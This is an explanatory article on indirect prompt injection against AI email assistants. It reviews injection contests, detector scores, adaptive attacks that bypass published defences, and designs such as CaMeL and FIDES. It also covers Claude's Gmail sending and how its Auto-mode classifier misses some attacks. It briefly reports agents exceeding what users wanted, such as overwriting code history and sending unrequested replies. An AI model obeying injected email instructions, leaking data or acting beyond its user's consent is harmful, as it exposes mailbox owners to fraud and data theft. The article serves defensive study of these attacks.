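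Horizon-Labs' detector was the best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2 per cent of injections on one and 100 per cent on the other, with almost no false alarms. Its developers had trained it on the kind of text agents read. It did much better than the classifiers in Microsoft's contest, but it caught only 37.7 per cent of BIPIA's injections. The benchmarks also use fixed attacks, and Liu expects an attacker who targets a particular detector to do better. A company choosing a detector for an email assistant would learn more from testing it on its own mail than from any published score.

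### Triggering the tool and winning a level

Fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded end to end. To succeed, the software had to retrieve the email, the defence had to let it through, and the model had to make exactly the tool call that the level required. Many attempts got only part of the way. For example, the model might call the sending tool with the wrong recipient or text, or a detector might flag an email that would otherwise have worked.

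The low rate reflects well on the defences, but it understates how often the assistant misbehaved. Contestants got no credit when the assistant sent an email with the wrong text, even though in a real mailbox that would still be an email the owner never asked for.

Success at a level is also a poor measure of how much damage an attack could do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends reporting results separately for each harmful task. The tasks in CAISI's own tests ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the five largest files in a user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average over such different tasks can hide a low but worrying success rate on the worst of them.

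### One per cent, a hundred times

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds safe until an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. About 300 attempts would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Reducing *p* to 0.1 per cent lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10 per cent, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails still has a chance of about 63 per cent.

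The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts may break this assumption in either direction.

Repeating an attack helps less if one that has failed is likely to fail again. Suppose one email in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but resending one of the 99 is pointless. CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, and average success rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every try had had an independent 57 per cent chance of working, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Success rates differed widely between the tasks, and repetition does little for an attack that almost never works.

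A provider can also make later attempts harder by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email. An attempt can only succeed if the assistant reads the email, which may depend on what the owner asks.

On the other hand, attackers learn from failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. They can practise on their own accounts, where any warning from the provider won't reach the victim. The 1 per cent average also includes both experts and people who tried the contest for an afternoon. The 63 per cent figure illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but it is not a forecast for any mailbox.

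### Replaying the attacks on other models

GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium were modest models even in 2024. The researchers later replayed attacks from the contest against other models. The attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 per cent against GPT-5 mini, and 32 per cent against Meta SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist injections. Newer models have since superseded all three.

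SecAlign's result is surprising given its earlier scores. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) took ordinary requests that came with data, such as a dish name and a request for its recipe, and inserted an unrelated request into the data. They then trained the model to answer the user's request rather than the inserted one. Fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeeded against the resulting 70-billion-parameter model on each of six benchmarks, including 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo.

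One reason for the gap is that those benchmarks were easier. Only 14.7 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the underlying Llama model without the special training. People wrote most benchmark attacks before the defence existed, whereas LLMail-Inject's contestants kept revising theirs against working defences. SecAlign was also trained on simple insertions, which may have prepared it poorly for emails that hundreds of people had refined.

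CAISI saw a similar jump when it tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack on AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks not used to develop it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is general. Its attacks, adapted to 12 published defences, bypassed most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

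Replay rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, used 4,300 injections from the same contest, which Abdelnabi had helped to organise. They asked SecAlign and the ordinary Llama model to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious, and neither ever sent a message. The instruction to flag suspicious content may have made the models less likely to follow the injections, and the two teams may have used different selections of attacks. The 32 per cent is therefore evidence that SecAlign can fail badly, but not a fixed property of the model.

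### A later contest with stronger models

Gray Swan, the firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, worked with several AI companies and government institutes to run a similar contest on leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

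The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker tried to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's reply from revealing what had happened, which made the task harder than the one in Microsoft's contest.

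In other ways, the participants had it easier. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack, read the agent's responses and try again before submitting an attack for judging. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

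For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants did not run out of attacks that worked. Even against the most resistant model, where 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, an attacker would have had about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries if the attempts had been independent.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models in the contest and the easiest to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less common. An attacker who breaks a resistant model may therefore be able to break several others with little extra work.

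Companies have since replaced these models too, and vendors' scores on their own injection tests have improved a great deal. Better models reduced the success rate of attacks, in one case to one attempt in 200, but not to zero, so the earlier contest's results weren't just a product of small models.

### Emails that look ordinary

Detectors and resistant models both depend on an injection differing from normal mail in some way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested injections that hardly differ. They wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had never given the assistant. In the other, it made an ordinary request.

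Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored these emails. A useful detector should give the email with the false claim a higher score than the neutral one. In random pairs of one email of each kind, the detectors did so between 43 and 59 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent. Nothing in the text was unusual enough to flag, because whether the claim was true depended on what the user had authorised.

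SecAlign's training made the model more likely to send replies the user hadn't requested. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary Llama model replied to 54 per cent of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88 per cent. SecAlign also replied to 85 per cent of the neutral emails, so the false claim made little difference to it. Both models failed mainly by treating a request for a summary as permission to reply. The replies in the published example only confirmed receipt of a document, which is far less harmful than leaking one.

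The two researchers also built an automated attacker that adjusted the circumstances described in an email. It succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time against one email assistant. Fixed attacks had succeeded against the same assistant less than 1 per cent of the time.

They argue from this that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking legitimate mail. For example, an email may say that a department head has approved a refund. If the assistant believes such claims, a liar can exploit it, and if it rejects them all, it will ignore real approvals. The argument is strong when the assistant has only the email to go on, but weaker when it can check company records or ask the owner. Both checks take time, though, and neither is possible for every claim a stranger might make.

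### From a test mailbox to real ones

LLMail-Inject used a simulated mailbox, which limits how far its results apply to real products. Attacking was easier in the contest because contestants didn't have to get past a spam filter or worry about a suspicious recipient, and failed attempts had no consequences. But the simulated assistant had fewer ways to leak data than Copilot, which loaded images, or ChatGPT, which opened web pages, and a contestant who found a route like those would not have scored.

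Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested working applications instead. They found 63 email agents on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, and connected them to test mailboxes filled with invented private data. They combined the applications with six language models and ten email services, which gave 870 instances. Their attack hijacked every instance, in fewer than two attempts on average. In a separate set of 480 controlled trials, it succeeded 73.54 per cent of the time.

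The 870 instances appear to count the pairing of each application with GPT-5.2 and Gmail twice, which would leave 807 different set-ups. This doesn't change the result, since the attacks succeeded against all of them. The choice of applications is a more important limit. Shared projects on GitHub may have fewer safeguards than the assistants of Microsoft, OpenAI or Google, so the attacks wouldn't necessarily always work against those companies' products. Newer models have also replaced the six tested.

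Still, people could install these agents and connect them to a real mailbox. Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors. Of these, 22 acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaws were still unfixed at publication, so the researchers withheld the catalogue numbers to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable software.

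## CaMeL: a design that offers a guarantee, and what it costs

Detectors and specially trained models make a stranger's instructions less likely to work. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes a system called CaMeL. It assumes that some of these instructions will still fool a model, and it limits what untrusted text can cause even then. Florian Tramèr, one of the designers, explained the reasoning in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*. He said models have become better at separating instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

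### Two models and a controller

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing the assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the owner's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller passes material between them.

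If the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the resulting summary as VAR2 and displays it to the owner. The privileged model receives the two names but none of the email's text, so instructions in the email cannot reach it.

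Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model may return an answer from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer exactly matches an item on the list.

He called his solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuaded the owner to do what the attacker wanted by hand.

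### Sending Bob a document

The CaMeL paper identified another gap. In its example, the owner asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes:

1. Find the notes from the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
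3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

If an attacker can write in the notes, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address at step 3. The privileged model doesn't see the address, so the assistant follows the plan correctly and sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this flaw in his design was new to him.

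CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a record to every value in it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the system, the record lists where the value came from and who may read it. The record for the address from step 3 shows that it came from the notes, and the document's record lists who may read it. When the program derives one value from another, the interpreter adds the original value's history to the new value's record.

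Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, a rule written in advance. A policy for email might permit a message only if the recipient is allowed to read everything in it. If Bob has access to the document, the assistant sends it without asking the owner. If the notes supplied an attacker's address, the check fails, even if the address looks like Bob's. The system can then refuse or ask the owner.

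| What an injection in the notes attempts | With two models alone | With CaMeL and this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the owner's other mail | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails for the same reason |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The attacker receives the document | The interpreter blocks the message or asks the owner |
| Substitute another document that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document | Bob receives the wrong document |
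| Put a false statement in a summary of the notes | The owner reads it | The owner reads it |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with preventing unauthorised data flows even when an injection changes a recipient or a file name. But an injection could still cause the assistant to send Bob the wrong document if he already has access to it, because that flow is authorised. A stricter policy could require approval whenever a file name comes from untrusted text, but then the owner would have to approve this ordinary request every time.

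### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. First, the assistant makes only the tool calls allowed by a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can determine which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one. Second, the system enforces its policy on every tool call, including the data passed to the tool.

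The first part would have blocked the hidden instruction in the October invoice emails. When a financial controller asks for a summary of the day's mail, the plan contains no forwarding step, so nothing in an email can make the assistant forward an invoice.

Sending 300 emails instead of one doesn't help an attacker against CaMeL either, because no email can add a step to the fixed plan. Repeated attempts can eventually beat a detector. Willison argues that a 99 per cent detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1 per cent that gets through.

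The guarantee depends on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. An owner who pastes a stranger's text into a request therefore exposes the planner directly to that text. The records must also be accurate, and the policy must forbid what the owner would object to. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee does not automatically carry over to a system where several CaMeL agents pass work to one another.

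The interpreter must also track every value correctly, and nobody has proved that CaMeL's does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases in which private information could influence an action without the interpreter recording that influence. Such tracking is easy to get wrong, and CaMeL's developers had already called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

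Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked security proofs. Attacks on an agent built with it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks. The proofs cover how information may flow through the program, so an attack can still succeed without contradicting them.

### How many tasks survive

Most tests of these designs use a benchmark called AgentDojo, which simulates a workplace with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the original version, which has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. In each security test, the agent works on a user's task with data that contains an injection meant to make it do something else. Researchers record both how often the injection succeeds and how often the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect security score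 without completing any tasks.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. CaMeL completed 53.6 per cent of tasks when it was not under attack, and none of the attacks against it succeeded. In the paper's own runs, GPT-4o without any defence completed 83.0 per cent of tasks, but 57.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes each request more expensive.

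Later tests by other teams found that CaMeL left more tasks unfinished than earlier tests had shown. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code, with an adapter, on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

Some of these failures come from the model that writes the program. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the model usually wrote the part of the program that retrieved information, then stopped before doing what the user had asked for. An email assistant that behaved this way would find the meeting notes but never write to Bob. The attack fails in such a run, but the user's task also goes undone, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that the assistant works.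 A model that writes better programs should reduce these failures without weakening the guarantee.

The comparison with an undefended agent also makes CaMeL look worse than it might be in use. Kolluri and colleagues point out that these tests count a task as failed if the policy blocks an action, although a real product could ask the user for approval and continue. The undefended agent acts without any approval, and few companies would release it that way. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that has to ask before every important action.

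### Why a score of zero isn't a guarantee

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, in which a language model removes suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns. With GPT-4o, it also stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and the agent completed 74.1 per cent of its tasks, far more than with CaMeL. On these figures alone, a developer would choose the simpler defence.

But the defence relies on a model recognising an attack, and its score covers only the attacks in the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves concluded that AgentDojo's attacks were weak and its scoring flawed, and they designed stronger attacks that adapt to a defence. An attacker who writes a new email may get it past the model that removes instructions. To defeat CaMeL, the attacker would have to find a mistake in the interpreter, the records or the policy. Engineers can look for such mistakes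 and permanently fix the ones they find, as they do with other software.

The simpler defence may well be the better choice for an assistant that handles unimportant mail and can't send any. The case for CaMeL is strongest when a single successful attack would do great harm, for example if the assistant can email a company's unpublished accounts to anyone.

### FIDES: letting the planner look

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks the origin of data but gives the planner more freedom than CaMeL does. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner in variables, much as CaMeL does, but the planner may read a variable's contents. After that, FIDES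 treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and blocks any action that requires a trusted context.

The planner can often avoid this with a narrow question. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. A quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants in a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A malicious email could still lead to a bogus meeting, but a yes or no is too short to contain new instructions.

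With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated the policies. AgentDojo recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that they were scoring errors. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. Hiding the text therefore accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks in these tests, but only the checks provided a guarantee.

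In the workplace tasks, the closest to an email assistant's job, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 75 per cent without the policy. With the policy, it completed 37 per cent, because reading almost any email made its context untrusted. FIDES completed 59 per cent under the policy. In the travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES' completion rate from 41 to 68 per cent.

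FIDES' guarantee also has limits. It restricts where data can go directly, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. In its standard form, FIDES applies its policy only to tool calls and treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. That version would not have caught EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image in the answer. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can check the final answer as well. Willison's 2023 rules for a model that reads untrusted text already covered links and images.

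### Answering the day's mail

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Debenedetti, Tramèr and others described six design patterns, including Willison's two models and CaMeL's written program. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents that do less.

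CaMeL's designers think it very unlikely that an email assistant will need to choose its actions based on what strangers write, and they expect a fixed plan to work for most requests. For instance, the assistant can plan how to handle "summarise today's mail and answer what is urgent" before it reads any messages. The plan is to fetch the day's messages, have a quarantined model judge whether each one is urgent, draft a reply to each urgent message and send it to the person who wrote.

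Another of their patterns makes this plan safer by giving each message to a separate copy of the quarantined model. A malicious email can still get classed as urgent and distort the reply to its sender, but it can't affect replies to anyone else.

What each reply may contain is harder to settle. Take a customer, Dave, who asks when his order will arrive, and a supplier, Carol, who has told the owner the date in another email. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and they allow a text that combines two sources to reach only people who may read both. For the reply to Dave, that gives

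{owner, Dave} ∩ {owner, Carol} = {owner}.

Dave isn't in the resulting set, so a strict policy blocks the reply even though the owner wanted it sent. The same policy would stop an attacker who emailed to ask for the owner's bank details. The records are identical in both cases, and only the meaning of the messages differs.

A looser policy could treat the owner's request to answer urgent mail as permission to disclose whatever the answers require. Dave would get his date, but an attacker could try to make the quarantined model add private information to a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this risk in their email example, where the user tells the assistant to send whatever information the sender requests. The plan stays the same, but a malicious email can influence what the assistant looks up and writes.

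An assistant built this way could therefore answer some mail on its own, such as a request that needs only an acknowledgement or a fact from the same conversation. The owner would have to approve replies that draw on anything else. This would be a useful product, but it would offer much less than the full-access assistant people imagine.

### When the email decides what to do

A fixed plan can't work when the owner says "deal with whatever this email asks". The assistant has to read the message to determine whether to book a meeting, pay a bill or forward a file, and the owner has deliberately let the sender choose the action.

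By Costa and colleagues' count, only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workplace tasks require the agent to choose its actions after seeing the data, compared with about 43 per cent of its Slack tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks. If real owners give their assistants vaguer instructions than the benchmark does, its workplace scores overstate how well these designs would work in practice.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that general-purpose agents need to revise their plans as they learn more, and that doing this securely is still a research problem. FIDES offers a partial solution. The quarantined model can match the email to one action on a short list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding a message, and the planner then carries it out. A stranger who sends an email can't add actions to the list but can still choose among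 them, so the owner has to be comfortable with a stranger triggering any of them. This makes forwarding a poor choice for the list unless the policy also restricts the recipient.

### Writing the rules and approving the exceptions

Someone has to write the policies, and the CaMeL paper lists this among its main limitations. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he still hadn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules. A developer could provide sensible defaults, but a law firm and a family need different rules about who may see what.

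A rule can also be too strict for one task and too loose for another. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* uses CaMeL's policy for a tool that sends money as an example. If a policy checked only who was being paid, an injection in retrieved text could still make the agent pay more than the user meant.

When no rule determines whether an action is allowed, CaMeL asks the owner, and frequent requests train people to approve without reading. Willison predicted this in 2023, and Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, supports his prediction. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't protect the owner from a bad message that they have approved.

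Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that designs like FIDES should nonetheless reduce this problem. Many agents already ask before every consequential action because they can't tell which ones are safe. An agent that tracks its data needs to ask only about actions its policy doesn't permit. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19.

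The paper's own system, Prudentia, goes further by telling the planner the policies, so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for the agent that always asked. With the newer o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for FIDES).

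The agent asks fewer questions partly because the user can vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. But a mistaken approval can then do much more harm, since everything in the email counts as trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. The tests were based on the assumption that users would stop harmful actions, so they don't measure how often people would vouch for the wrong email.

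None of these designs protects the owner from a false summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The assistant takes no forbidden action, but the owner never learns what the other messages said. Emails like those Barracuda found, which try to plant a false priority in the summary, could also work. Showing where each statement in a summary came from would help a careful reader, and the system already records that information.

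The designs don't prevent honest mistakes either. Kolluri and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover a model that misunderstands its user. If the planner takes "suggest what to delete" as an order to delete, the interpreter will carry out that plan.

### Newer designs and the first tools for developers

Other researchers have tried to complete more tasks by relaxing some of CaMeL's restrictions. SecureClaw lets the model choose its next action after each result, as an ordinary agent does, and completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison. *Kairos* (2026) reports a larger gain. In one set of its runs, the Kairos system completed 76.5 per cent of tasks under attack, averaged across the four settings, while CaMeL with its policies on completed 37.0 per cent and an undefended agent completed 72.0 per cent. Without an attack, Kairos completed only slightly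 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, 84.6 per cent against 87.0.

The attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Kairos and 0.4 per cent against CaMeL. CaMeL's figure may be above zero because of how AgentDojo scores attacks, since Costa and colleagues found that it sometimes records a success when a policy has blocked the action. In a fixed test, most people would accept about one percentage point more successful attacks in return for twice as many completed tasks. That trade is less attractive for a mailbox, where a stranger can keep trying, unless the developer can show that the remaining successes are harmless.

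Developers can now use some of this research. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the toolkit labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls automatically. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that bring the same tracking to the company's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI, and to the Model Context Protocol.

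A developer using the toolkit to build an email assistant would still have to decide which parts of a message to trust. Costa and colleagues suggest treating the sender's address as trusted if mail servers have authenticated it, and the body as untrusted. The assistant could then safely address a reply to the sender, but the developer would still need a rule for what the reply may reveal.

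## Claude in Gmail: a widely used assistant is allowed to send

In August 2026, Anthropic began letting its assistant, Claude, send email from users' Gmail accounts. Anthropic gives no guarantee like CaMeL's about what a stranger's email can cause Claude to do. It relies on the user to approve each message or, in a newer mode, on an automatic check that decides which messages Claude can send without the user seeing them.

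### From reading to sending

In April 2025, Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* announced that Claude could search a user's Google Workspace, the office software that includes Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, paying users could ask about their mail and get answers with links to the source messages. Claude could not create or change emails.

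Google's consent screen later mentioned permission to send email, but the software company Fyxer noted that Anthropic had not enabled sending. Fyxer saw this as a design decision rather than a technical obstacle, because Claude could already create and delete calendar events. Since users had already granted permission to send, only Anthropic's own software prevented Claude from doing so.

Business customers were the first to be able to send email with Claude. Claude became able to draft, send and organise mail through Microsoft 365 on 7 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Administrators had to consent to the wider permissions on Microsoft's side and enable the new tools before any employee could use them.

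Gmail followed about six weeks later, and individuals could connect it without an administrator. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists 24 tools in the connector that links Claude to the mail service. Three send mail, one each for new messages, replies and forwards. Others search, draft, label, create filters and move messages to the trash. None deletes mail permanently. A separate Anthropic documentation page still wrongly describes the connector as read-only.

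### Whether Claude asks before it sends

The launch worried people partly because of the headlines. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, on the technology site 9to5Google, said that a reply could go out "sight-unseen". TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* also said that Claude could send without asking permission. Both articles went on to explain that the user had to request the reply and that Claude asked for approval by default, so in August most users would have had to choose the option the headlines described.

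Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* reported the same default in September. Claude could use its reading tools freely, but each tool that changed or sent something was set to "Needs approval". Users could switch any of them to "Always allow" or block it.

The default has since weakened. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude now asks for approval by default only "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send, reply and forward without asking, unless an automatic check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On 22 October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The August headlines are now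 closer to the truth for people on those plans than when they were published.

| Setting | What happens when Claude tries to send a message |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude asks the user each time |
| Auto | The message goes out unless the check flags it or the organisation requires approval |
| Skip all approvals | The message goes out and nothing checks it |
| Sending tool set to "Always ask", where available | Claude asks, even in Auto mode |
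| Sending tool blocked | The message does not go out |

Anthropic offers the Skip setting in its browser extension and desktop app, and advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. An inbox that receives mail from strangers does not meet that condition.

Companies have firmer controls. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner (the person in charge of the account) must enable the Gmail connector before any member can use it. The owner can then set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for all members, who can't override the choice. Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have also been able to set different permissions for different roles. If a role's setting differs from the organisation's, the stricter one applies. A company could let its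 support staff send email through Claude but limit its financial controllers to drafting. That limit would have stopped Claude from forwarding the fake invoices of October.

### How the automatic check works

Auto mode began in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two parts. One scans whatever the tools return, such as a web page or a file, and adds a warning to Claude's context if the text looks like an injection. The other, a language model acting as a classifier, reviews actions with real potential for harm before they run.

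The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and the tools' results. This prevents injected instructions from reaching the classifier directly and prevents Claude from justifying a bad action to it.

In the earlier example, a customer named Dave asks when his order will arrive. If the Gmail check works like the one in Claude Code, it receives the owner's request and the finished reply, but not Dave's question or the supplier's email with the date. It would then have trouble determining whether Dave should be given that date.

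In Anthropic's tests, the classifier had most trouble judging whether the user had consented. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted, and the classifier let about nine of them (17 per cent) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. An instruction to an email assistant such as "Answer what is urgent" is at least as vague.

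### What the injection tests measured

Anthropic has published more about attacks on Claude Code than about attacks on the Gmail connector, and it used the coding tests to strengthen Auto mode in its other products.

In an early test, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to move data out. Anthropic then hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against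 taking 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

The best results came from tests by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 72 injection scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in Auto mode. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed fraud or stolen login details. Claude itself resisted nearly all the attacks even with all approvals and checks turned off. They succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03 per cent without it, but OpenAI has since released newer versions of both.

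Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, so the test measured repeated attempts but not the revisions an adaptive attacker would make. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the three models that resisted them. If each scenario counts as one attack, zero successes in 72 is compatible with up to about 4 per cent of new attacks working.

In some scenarios a tool returned text to the agent, as the Gmail connector does, while in others the agent worked from screenshots of a browser. The text scenarios are closer to email. But the users in these tests had given a coding agent a task, whereas the owner of a mailbox often wants Claude to do what a sender asks. A low rate on coding tasks is encouraging for email, but Anthropic would need to test the connector on realistic mailboxes to show how far that result applies.

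### What approval catches

An owner who reads each message before it goes out can catch many problems that no classifier would. They know, for example, which customer is touchy about money and which colleague must not hear about the reorganisation yet. They would also refuse to send the resignation letter from OpenAI's demonstration.

Owners can't catch some mistakes just by reading a message before they approve it. To notice a wrong delivery date in a reply, the owner has to open another email and check. A busy controller might approve the forward requested in October's fake invoices. And if Claude fails to answer an urgent message, there is no reply to approve, so the approval step can't catch the mistake.

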